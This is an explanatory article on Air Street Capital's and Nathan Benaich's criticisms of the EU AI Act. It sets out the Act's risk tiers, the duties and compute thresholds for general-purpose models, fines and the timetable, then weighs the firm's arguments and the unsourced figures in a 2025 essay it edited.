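# Air Street's views on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

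## Air Street, Nathan Benaich and what the EU AI Act requires

Air Street Capital is a venture capital firm that invests in artificial intelligence companies in Europe and North America. Nathan Benaich founded it in 2019 and runs it alone. Benaich also writes about AI policy, and since 2023 he has argued against large parts of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). He is most critical of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products.

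### The firm and its publications

In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) traces his interest in AI to a PhD in cancer research and computational biology in the early 2010s. He has backed AI companies since 2013. Air Street raised its third fund, of $232 million, in March 2026. It was the largest venture fund in Europe with a solo general partner, meaning one person makes the investment decisions, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026).

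Benaich's views on regulation appear in three publications. Air Street Press carries essays and policy memos. A monthly newsletter, long called Guide to AI, covers research, companies and politics. The State of AI Report is a long annual survey that Benaich and Ian Hogarth first published in 2018. Benaich now edits it, and the ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. Each edition includes predictions for the coming year, which he grades in the next one. Some material under the Air Street name gives other people's opinions, including Air Street Press pieces that guest authors wrote and Benaich edited, and comments by panellists at the firm's events.

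The firm has lobbied before. Benaich's project Spinout.fyi campaigned for better terms for founders who start companies from university research. When Air Street Capital announced its third fund, it said the UK government had accepted key parts of the project's proposals.

Air Street has a direct financial interest in AI regulation. In spring 2025, Air Street Capital said it invested $500,000 to $10 million per company. With its third fund, the firm raised the upper limit to $15 million for early rounds and $25 million for a few later ones. It makes money when these companies grow, so it gains from light regulation of them. Two of them, Black Forest Labs and Poolside, develop their own AI models. Two others, Lambda and Crusoe, supply computing infrastructure and stand to gain from policies that favour building more of it, so Air Street has a financial interest in what Benaich proposes as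 well as what he opposes. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a DeepLearning.AI review of the 2025 State of AI Report, mentions that Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest in the report without specifying them.

An interest of this kind is a good reason to check the factual claims, though it does not refute an argument. Most of those claims are about a law whose text anyone can read.

### Rules for systems

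The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes the Act as a scheme with four levels of risk. An AI system's level depends on what it is for.

The Act bans the uses in its top risk tier. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the law as first enacted, lists eight in Article 5. They include social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and software that infers people's emotions at work or in school (unless for medical or safety reasons).

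High-risk systems rank below these, and the law permits them under detailed conditions. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices and lifts do, or because it is a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and policing. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks over the system's whole life, use good data, keep logs, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and ensure adequate accuracy and security. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work, has lighter duties.

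A system in one of the areas listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A provider who relies on this exemption has to document the reasoning, and the exemption does not cover any system that profiles individuals.

The third level concerns transparency. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Everything else falls into the fourth level, minimal risk. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU at this level, including spam filters. It says the Act has no rules for them, which is nearly right, though Article 4 as first enacted required every provider and deployer, whatever the risk,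 to make sure that staff knew enough about AI.

### How models came into the law

The Commission's proposal for the Act, published on 21 April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted systems by their intended purpose, and a large language model has no single purpose. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The member states' governments added rules for general-purpose AI in the negotiating position they adopted that December, and the European Parliament did so in the position it adopted in June 2023. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on the scheme that is now Chapter V of the Act.

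Unlike the Act's other rules, those for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models apply to the model itself, however it is later used. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a third uses the tool to hire. The first company has the duties of a GPAI provider, the second is the provider of a high-risk system, and the third is that system's deployer. If the second company had built a spam filter instead, it would lose nearly all of its duties, but the first company's duties would not change.

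The Commission justifies the additional layer by saying that these models are becoming the basis for many AI systems in the EU, and that some could carry large-scale risks if they are very capable or widely used. A company that builds on a model also needs information about it that only the model's developer has.

The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market fall outside the definition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company does not automatically become a GPAI provider by fine-tuning someone else's model (training it further for a particular task).

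The Act affects Air Street's portfolio companies in different ways. Black Forest Labs and Poolside could have duties as model providers. Synthesia and ElevenLabs sell synthetic video and speech, which the marking rule covers. Delian Alliance Industries makes autonomous defence systems, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. A portfolio company that builds on another firm's model benefits from the model rules, because the supplier must give it documentation and it can complain to the regulator if the supplier does not.

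### What a GPAI provider has to do

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. According to the European Commission's summary of its July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale.

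The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, has four main duties for every provider of such a model:

1. Write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation. Keep it current, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises GPAI models) or to national authorities on request.
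2. Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Trade secrets keep their legal protection.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must detect and respect the opt-outs by which rights holders can refuse the mining of their works for data.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The template asks for the main datasets and the top internet domains.

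A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Providers that decline the code must still meet the duties and demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

Open-source models are partly exempt. If the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and the developer publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, the first two duties do not apply and the developer does not need a representative in the EU. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

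Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, whether to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a hundred times the guideline figure for counting as a GPAI model at all. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need

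6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just under the line. Twice as much text would take it over.

A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that the model will cross it, and may argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission decides. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. This is quicker than passing a new law, so the drafters made at least this number easier to update, which matters for the later dispute over whether the Act is out of date. By May 2026 the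 Commission described the threshold as under review.

Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development and use. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article sets no figures for the number of tests, the level of security or the acceptable remaining risk, and leaves these to codes of practice and technical standards.

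### Enforcement, fines and the original timetable

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. The Commission alone enforces it for GPAI models, through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API (a software interface) or its source code, order a provider to reduce a systemic risk and, as its strongest measure, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

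The AI Act's highest fines are for banned practices, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of most duties for high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, again whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models up to the same maximum for intentional or negligent breaches. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines.

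Article 99, which governs fines on systems, caps the fine for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such clause. A startup with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a fine of at most €600,000 if it breaks the high-risk rules. If it develops a GPAI model and breaks the model rules, it faces up to €15 million, although the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate.

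Under Article 113, the Act applies in stages. The dates below are from the law as first enacted, and the deadline for older models comes from Article 111.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers; governance bodies; penalties, except fines on GPAI providers |
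| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Annex III high-risk uses, transparency, and the Commission's powers and fines over GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in regulated products; deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the dates for the high-risk rules, but the GPAI duties and their enforcement began on schedule. The duties bound providers of new models for a year before the Commission could demand documents, evaluate models or impose fines.

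## 2023 and 2024: against broad legislation, for infrastructure

Benaich wrote, "Regulating AI isn't like regulating Airbus," in a short signed statement in *State of European Tech* (2023), a survey of the continent's technology companies. He did not explain the comparison, but he next discussed governments that try to "guide innovation" through large-scale legislation, so he probably meant the way European states built up and steered the aircraft maker. He said such legislation would slow progress and strengthen "a small clique of US tech companies". He wanted Europe to treat AI like any other tool and to judge its risks by context.

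Air Street Press developed these claims over the next year in essays written as "we", which give the firm's view but may not be in Benaich's own words. Benaich and Alex Chalmers both signed the December 2023 newsletter. *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) introduces Chalmers as Air Street's platform lead and a regular writer for the Press.

### Computing, spinouts and venture funds

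In the same statement, Benaich said governments should instead provide infrastructure, which he considered the most valuable thing they could offer. He also asked for public cloud capacity for startups, an end to "feudal" university spinout policies, and easier rules for setting up venture funds, all of which stood to benefit him as a fund manager.

The spinout proposal has the best record, because Benaich's Spinout.fyi campaign won over the UK government on it. Air Street argued that universities' usual terms made it impossible for founders to raise money, and collected data and experiences from hundreds of founders. In Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI* (2023), Benaich and Chalmers attribute the success to two years of such work.

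The firm's advice on computing became more specific in 2024. In March, Air Street Press's *The State of AI* (2024) praised 17 Chinese city governments for giving startups vouchers for computing time, and told European governments to take note. Two months later, its *State of AI newsletter May 2024* warned governments against a "cargo cult mentality" in buying AI hardware, since some companies and investors had bought chips and then struggled to find a use for them. The two pieces of advice are consistent, because a voucher pays for computing that a startup already wants, while a state that builds a cluster has to guess at demand. Benaich's 2023 call to build out public capacity is closer to building a cluster, which is the riskier option.

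European AI companies were also short of money. *State of European Tech* counted 11 funding rounds of $100 million or more for them in the first three quarters of 2023, compared with 37 for American ones, and Europe had no billion-dollar rounds. The AI Act was still under negotiation, so its duties cannot have caused that gap, although the prospect of them may have put off some investors. The figures support Benaich's programme more than his warning about legislation.

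### The British alternative

In 2023 the UK government proposed to leave AI to its existing regulators, with a central unit to watch for risks that no single regulator could see. Shortly before the AI Safety Summit in the UK that November, Air Street Press called this the best model of AI regulation available. It reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its risks depend mostly on where people use it, and the people who know a field are best placed to deal with them. The medicines regulator already knew how to set standards for medical devices, and the data protection regulator had already investigated facial recognition. Air Street compared the approach with Britain's response to the personal computer. Britain adapted consumer standards and passed laws such as the Computer Misuse Act once specific problems had appeared, rather than creating a government office for the PC.

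Air Street qualified its praise in the essay. It disclosed that it invests in AI companies and is sceptical of the most pessimistic accounts of the technology. It accepted that regulation might have to tighten as capabilities grew. It also worried that sectoral regulators lacked technical staff, and thought the government too optimistic about the regulators' ability to settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

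Air Street then made three objections to the EU's Act, which still existed only as competing drafts. The first was that broad legislation adapts slowly. Air Street said legislators had added rules for foundation models (then the usual name for what the Act calls general-purpose models) late and carelessly, so many providers would be regulated twice. The rules did come late, but the double regulation was narrower than Air Street feared, because under the final Act a model developer takes on the high-risk duties only if it also supplies a high-risk system.

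Air Street's second objection concerned enforcement. It read the Parliament's draft as forcing each country to set up one dedicated AI regulator, which would shut out existing agencies with knowledge of fields like health. The final law mostly avoids this. Article 74 leaves AI in products such as medical devices to the authorities that already supervise those products, which is close to what Air Street admired in Britain. Air Street also doubted that member states would find enough money and experts, and the change in the text did not resolve that concern.

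The third objection, that the Act would concentrate power in large companies, needs a longer test and comes at the end of this section.

Air Street argued that Britain could do without a statute, citing as proof Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's agreement with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for early access to their most powerful models. By May 2024, Air Street Press was reporting that only Google DeepMind had let the UK's AI Safety Institute test a model before full release. The June issue of *State of AI* (2024) compared the labs' latest safety commitments to a customer's non-binding letter of interest, which startup founders know to be worth nothing. Anthropic later submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing before release, and Air Street wrote approvingly of the joint British and American tests of that model in the December issue of *The State of AI* (2024). But the institute could still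 test only the models that companies chose to hand over, and Air Street's own reporting is good evidence of how much that limited it.

### Uses or models

A stricter version of the idea that risk depends on context holds that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French model developer Mistral AI, argued for this in a November 2023 statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine and said there is nothing to regulate until it has a use. He added that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it, and that governments instead ban the malware and strengthen networks.

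Germany, France and Italy took up the same position. According to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, on 10 November 2023 they strongly opposed the Parliament's approach to foundation models, and they then proposed removing the model-specific rules from the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found the same argument in lobby papers from the German developer Aleph Alpha. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

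In reply, the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued that an Act covering only applications would burden everyday uses and smaller businesses, while the few large companies that make the models would regulate themselves. The think tank cited industry leaders and more than 45,000 small digital companies as supporters of duties for model makers. It compared a law on applications alone to an inspector who checks individual rooms and ignores the design of the building.

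This reply is right that the three governments' proposal would not have added to the duties of a startup that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. The startup has the high-risk duties whether or not the model's developer has any. But the proposal would have made those duties harder to meet, because the startup needs information that only the developer has. The startup could ask for it in a contract, but a small customer has little leverage over a large supplier. Mensch's comparison with C fails here because a programming language has a public specification, which a trained model lacks.

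The same reasoning does not justify the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which rest on the fear that someone could do great harm with a very capable model outside any use that the Act regulates. Mensch would punish the person who does the harm. His opponents think that would come too late if the harm is large enough, and that only the developer can prevent it. Most of this disagreement depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are. In Air Street Press' *The case for open source AI*, from early 2024, the firm put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions and cited a RAND study in which language models were no better than search engines at helping to plan a biological attack. The study tested the models of the time, but the systemic-risk rules were written mainly for later ones.

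The negotiators kept duties for models in their December 2023 deal. Benaich and Chalmers reported the compromise in their newsletter without judging it. The three governments held out for changes until February 2024, when they gave up without winning meaningful concessions, according to Akin's *Final EU AI Act Text Gets Crucial Nod from EU Countries* (2024). Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France had wanted a higher threshold for systemic risk and a narrower rule on copyright transparency.

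The lobbying had more effect before the December deal. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that most of the binding obligations in the Parliament's version had gone. Air Street Press was relieved for much the same reason, and wrote that open source had faced an existential threat in the Act, "with disaster narrowly averted through last minute lobbying". Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". He had just won concessions and had some reason to sound satisfied, but his remark still counts against the claim that the Act as passed would crush European model developers.

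### What carries over from California

Air Street wrote little about the EU AI Act during 2024. The Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, as Meyer reported in *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* (2024), but the policy section of Air Street's *State of AI newsletter April 2024* does not mention the vote. The June issue omits the Council's approval in May, and the December issue omits the first draft of the code of practice. No post title in Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2024) names the Act, though that year's State of AI Report included a prediction about it.

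Air Street made its most detailed case against regulating models in June 2024, when it attacked California's SB-1047 in *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*. The bill would have created a safety and liability regime for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Only some of Air Street's objections apply to the EU's rules.

One was about the bill's threshold, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Air Street argued that if a developer trained a poor model at that scale, much smaller models would match it and fall under the law, and that a large company might even do this on purpose to burden its rivals. That cannot happen under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which uses a fixed count of operations. But the underlying complaint, that computing power and performance are different things, also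 applies to the EU's rule. Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text than was efficient for its size, so that it would run on widely available hardware. A model built this way reaches the EU's threshold with less capability than an efficiently trained one, and its provider then has to persuade the Commission that it is an exception.

Air Street's objections about liability apply much less to the EU Act. Air Street said the bill would make developers responsible for misuse of their models and require them to prove that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage. The EU Act sets no such test and does not make providers liable for what their users do. But it also sets no acceptable level of remaining systemic risk, so a cautious company could still find it hard to know when it has done enough. In its June newsletter, Air Street Press also objected that developers would need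 a remote kill switch and the power to delete every copy of a model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. The EU's rules have no equivalent requirement, though the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

Air Street also raised an objection that applies well to the EU. It said that supporters of such laws reassure politicians that the rules affect only a tiny fraction of models. This can be true but misleading, because the few models above a threshold may be the capable ones that researchers and companies use.

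Air Street also criticized weak arguments on its own side. It said the case for regulating applications instead of technology was true to an extent, but not "as robust as it sounds", since governments regulate radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies. This complicates Benaich's statement the year before that Europe should treat AI like any other tool, since that may sometimes mean regulating the tool itself. Air Street also told opponents of the bill that asking legislators to do nothing was hopeless, and that they should offer alternatives, such as more expertise inside regulators, clearer liability, and new rules for high-risk applications where existing law falls short. The last proposal is close to the purpose of the EU Act's list of high-risk uses.

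### Do the rules entrench large firms?

Benaich's claim that legislation empowers a few American companies rests on the cost of compliance. Much of that cost is the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small companies more. Air Street added in its essay on open source that startups depend on free models, and if regulation makes those scarce, a handful of companies can charge whatever they like for access.

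Air Street's main precedent was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In the summit essay, Air Street Press said that large technology companies had welcomed the law and that it had entrenched their power. In the California essay, less than a year later, it wrote that these companies would have killed the GDPR if they could, and that any competitive advantage was probably not worth the legal bills and fines. Both accounts can be partly true, since a law may hurt large companies but hurt small ones more. But in the later essay Air Street Press no longer treats such laws as a gift to incumbents. The lobbying over the AI Act is consistent with this later account, since Corporate Europe Observatory describes Google, OpenAI and Microsoft campaigning against duties for models.

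The Act's thresholds allow a more direct test. When the Parliament voted, according to the same group, GPT-4 was the only model in the world above the line for systemic risk, so the heaviest duties fell on OpenAI alone. Air Street's newsletters contain enough detail to place some other models of the time by the rule of thumb for training compute (six operations per parameter per token). Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens:

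6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold of 10^25. A version with 400 billion parameters, which Meta had announced, would come to 3.6 × 10^25 on the same amount of text and lose most of the open-source exemption. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B uses 39 billion parameters at a time, and would have needed about 43 trillion tokens to cross the line, nearly three times what Meta used. In 2024, then, the upper tier put its costs on very large companies and left Europe's best-known challenger out. Air Street's fear for open models was justified only for the largest of them, which at that point meant a model from Meta.

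The entrenchment argument is stronger against the lower tier. The Commission's later guideline figure of 10^23 FLOP covers almost any serious language model. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which runs on a phone, falls just under it at 7.5 × 10^22, and the 7-billion-parameter version exceeds it. A small company that sells a closed model has the same four basic duties as Google, and Article 101 gives it no lower cap on fines. If it publishes an open model instead, it has only two of those duties, so the final Act addressed much of what Air Street had said about open source in 2023. The argument depends on how much the remaining paperwork costs a small developer, and Air Street did not give a figure for that in these essays.

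## Early to mid-2025: the claim that the Act is out of date, and the proposed alternative

After writing little about the Act for a year, Air Street Press published an essay entirely about it, Max Cutler's *Is the EU AI Act actually useful?*. Cutler is an independent writer, and Benaich edited the piece. It is undated, but appears to be from the spring or early summer of 2025, because it cites a policy document of 9 April 2025 and mentions an American AI plan expected that July.

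The wording is Cutler's, but Air Street later treated the argument as its own. In Air Street Press' *AI, power, and politics* (2025), a write-up of a panel held that June, the firm called the piece "our earlier essay". It summarized the essay as arguing that without careful recalibration the Act risks putting risk aversion ahead of innovation, which is milder than Cutler's claim that the Act will quite likely be obsolete before it fully applies.

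### The Act's age

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. Cutler counts 14 versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had released by the time of the essay. Cutler most emphasizes August 2030, almost ten years after the proposal, and compares the result to regulating today's smartphones on BlackBerry design principles.

That date is the wrong one to stress. It concerns only high-risk systems used by public authorities, as the essay says, and marks the end of the Act's grace period for older systems of that kind. Every other rule was due to apply by August 2027, a little over six years after the proposal. That is still slow, and the 2026 amendment has since delayed the high-risk rules further.

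The Act's age does not by itself make it out of date, however. The duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for. An employer that ranked applicants with simple scoring software in 2021 may now use a large language model, but keeping logs and having a person check the results makes as much sense as before. The rules for models are also newer than Cutler suggests. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), a law review article, describes a core built for predictive AI and modeled on product safety law, plus "later-drafted provisions" on general-purpose AI that depart from that model. Those provisions govern GPT-4, and negotiators agreed on them nine months after it came out.

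The better evidence for Cutler came a year later, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators gave technological and social developments since the Act's adoption as a reason. The original list of banned practices had missed a harm that soon became common, but legislators could fix this by adding to the list, without having to change the rest of the Act.

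Cutler's complaint about slowness is also hard to reconcile with the criticism that the Act was rushed. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes a September 2025 interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft, blamed alarmism and time pressure. Air Street had complained in 2023 that legislators added the model rules late and carelessly. If haste caused the worst drafting, a faster legislature would not have helped.

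The essay's foreign comparisons are also inconclusive. Cutler says America and China are both "playing to win", but describes China as a heavy regulator, with binding rules since 2021, technical standards for content filtering and ethics reviews during development. So a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete. Cutler also concedes that the American approach, which relies on existing agencies and voluntary guidelines, could leave dangerous gaps in oversight.

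### What the Act asked of German firms

The essay's main evidence of harm comes from Matthias Fuchs, who runs Tiger Cow Studios, an AI automation agency in Berlin. He told Cutler that roughly 60% of the prototypes his agency had built for the German Mittelstand (small and medium-sized, often family-owned companies) "have never left the lab". He said potential clients ban tools like ChatGPT completely because they are unsure how to comply with the Act.

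The 60% figure is one man's estimate about his own clients, and he sells what they declined to use. He does not say how many of the prototypes failed because of the Act, and the essay gives no comparable figure for an agency outside the EU. Many prototypes fail everywhere because they are too expensive or don't work well enough.

The Act did not require any company to ban language models, and in spring 2025 it required very little of most such clients. Only the bans and the duty to ensure staff AI literacy applied by then. The bans covered practices such as social scoring, which few manufacturers would want to use. The upcoming duties for models would fall on OpenAI, not on a company using ChatGPT. A firm that used a chatbot to draft emails or search its manuals would not have the high-risk duties even once they applied.

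A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act*, advises anyone who hears that the Act is destroying European innovation to "ask how". For the typical Mittelstand client, the only answer in Fuchs's quotation is uncertainty. A commenter under Cutler's essay asked why a company would wait for the Act before doing anything if it takes so long to apply, and attributed the waiting to a lack of entrepreneurship.

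Still, some clients faced real uncertainty. A company that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name counts as the system's provider, not just its deployer. A machine maker that hired an agency to build a tool for ranking job applicants could therefore end up with the heavier duties of a provider. It could also be hard to tell whether a tool was high-risk, and in a 2026 review the European Commission said it was still preparing guidelines on that question. The European Parliament and Council later accepted that delays with standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened the duty on staff knowledge because it was a particular burden on smaller companies.

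Professional critics also have trouble with the text. Silicon Continent's *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* gives the example of an AI bank teller that uses real-time biometrics, which it says two humans would have to supervise. But the two-person rule covers systems that identify people remotely, and the Act excludes systems that only confirm that a customer is who they claim to be, which is what a bank teller would normally need. If economists who write about the Act can miss this exception, a company with no lawyer may well decide to avoid the whole subject. Clearer guidance would fix that problem without changing the duties themselves.

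### Figures without a source

Cutler writes that "probably less than 5%" of what the EU will ultimately implement existed almost a year after the Act's adoption. By then the bans were in force, the Commission had issued guidelines on them, the AI Office existed and the code of practice had reached its third draft. Cutler gives no source for the figure and does not specify whether it counts articles, guidelines, standards or authorities, so it is best read as a rhetorical way of saying "not much".

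The essay also attributes three targets to the Commission: 75% of EU enterprises using AI by 2030, a doubling of AI startups to 12,000, and a 65% cut in high-risk AI incidents. The first is a loose version of a real target, which counts companies that use AI, cloud computing or big data. Searches found no source for the other two. The most likely source in the essay's list is a Commission staff document on monitoring the Act, SWD(2024) 238, but searches for that title and number found nothing. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published in April, counts more than 6,800 AI startups in the EU, so doubling them would give more than 13,600. The incident target is also odd because providers of high-risk systems did not yet have to report serious incidents under the Act, so there was no official total from which to measure a 65% cut.

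None of this affects the essay's main argument, but nobody should repeat the two targets as EU policy. The source list also gives "XXX" as the number of an implementing regulation on sandboxes, which suggests that neither the author nor the editor checked the references closely.

### The number of supervisors

Cutler calls the Act's supervision a "governance Frankenstein". The essay lists the AI Office, a board of member states, a scientific panel and an advisory forum at EU level. Each country adds market surveillance authorities, private bodies that certify products, notifying authorities that approve those bodies, and sandboxes where companies test systems under supervision.

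The list is accurate, but in practice most companies deal with only one or two of the bodies on it. The board, the panel and the forum advise the authorities and do not inspect anyone. A model developer answers to the AI Office. The maker of a hiring tool answers to a national authority and assesses its own product, since within Annex III only biometric systems can need an outside certifier. A medical device company already had a certifier before the Act.

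A company that sells in many countries has a stronger complaint, because 27 sets of authorities may interpret the same rule differently. The European Parliament and Council warned the authorities against overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. In 2025, though, delays were a bigger problem than the number of supervisors. Many national authorities were late, and several did not exist yet, which left companies with nobody to ask.

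### Access to supercomputers

Cutler says there is no better example of Europe's "regulatory folly" than EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys the EU's supercomputers and allocates time on them. Researchers have to write long technical applications, pass several rounds of review, wait up to six months and then report on everything down to energy use.

According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, two Council regulations and the undertaking's own access policy govern who gets time on its supercomputers. The AI Act plays no part, so repealing it would not shorten the queue. At most, EuroHPC is evidence that EU bodies administer things slowly, which is a different criticism from overregulation.

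The six-month figure is correct but applies only to Extreme Scale access, the mode for the very largest projects. Most of the EuroHPC documents in Cutler's source list are about that mode. The table combines information from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), its pages for individual modes, including *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, and *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

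| Access mode | Meant for | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and new users, small allocations | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and startups, up to 50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days |
| Benchmark and Development | Testing and writing code | 2 to 3 weeks |
| AI for Science | AI research projects | 1 month after the deadline |
| Regular | Large projects | 4 months after the deadline |
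| Extreme Scale | The very largest projects | 6 months after the deadline |

EuroHPC opened the Playground mode on 9 April 2025, the date of the access policy that Cutler cites. EuroHPC JU slides from November 2024 already show a one-month track for AI projects, with deadlines starting in April 2024. EuroHPC JU (2025) also set aside up to 30% of its share of computing time for industrial AI projects, free for small companies. The essay mentions none of these routes.

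In one respect it understates the problem. Extreme Scale has only two deadlines a year, in May and October in 2026, so a team that just misses the first can wait almost a year for its answer. The fast modes are no substitute for a team that wants to train a very large model. If a modern AI chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, a full Fast Lane allocation gives

50,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

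which is a little less than the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. Reaching the threshold for systemic risk would take about 140 such allocations. A startup that wants to adapt an existing model is well served, then, and a would-be rival to OpenAI is not.

A reader who had used LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, since 2023 disputed the essay's account in the comments. As a PhD student with hardly any publications, the reader had done the paperwork in a couple of hours and received 200,000 GPU hours within two weeks. The reader's group had since won five or six projects, and the only reporting required was an acknowledgement in its papers. This is one group's experience, and EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* do list a report among users' duties. One possible explanation is that EuroHPC manages at most half of the time on machines like LUMI and their host countries allot the rest, perhaps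 with lighter rules. The comment is still good evidence that six months was not the usual wait.

### The four proposals

Cutler ends with four one-sentence recommendations. The first is to cut administrative burdens and shorten approval times. Air Street could have written this in 2023, and few people would object to it, but Cutler doesn't name any procedure to drop or deadline to meet. The EU was already doing some of this. In April 2025, the European Commission had announced a free AI Act Service Desk to answer companies' questions. The 2026 amendment later gave all small and medium-sized companies a simpler way to meet the quality management duty, an option the Act had limited to the very smallest companies.

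The second proposal is an independent supranational body that can act quickly and prevent conflicting national approaches. The AI Office already has this role for general-purpose models, but it is part of the Commission and so is not independent. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended its remit to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The body Cutler proposes would presumably also take over supervision of hiring tools, credit scoring and other AI uses from national authorities. Cutler does not specify whether it would replace those authorities or sit above them, which would add another regulator to the existing ones.

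This proposal contradicts Air Street's 2023 case for leaving AI to the regulators of each field. A single EU regulator would be even further from those regulators' expertise than the single national regulators the firm objected to then. A startup would benefit from having to satisfy one authority instead of 27, but Cutler does not discuss the loss of expertise.

The third proposal would replace "restrictive compliance mandates" with incentives, so that companies comply to earn rewards rather than to avoid penalties. It is the most radical of the four proposals and the least developed. Cutler does not say what the reward would be, who would pay for it, or what would happen to a company that turned it down. A subsidy might persuade a developer to document its model better, but it would be unlikely to stop a company that makes its money by scraping faces from the internet, unless it exceeded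 what the company earned from scraping. The proposal also does not fit Air Street's 2023 preference for narrow laws against specific wrongs.

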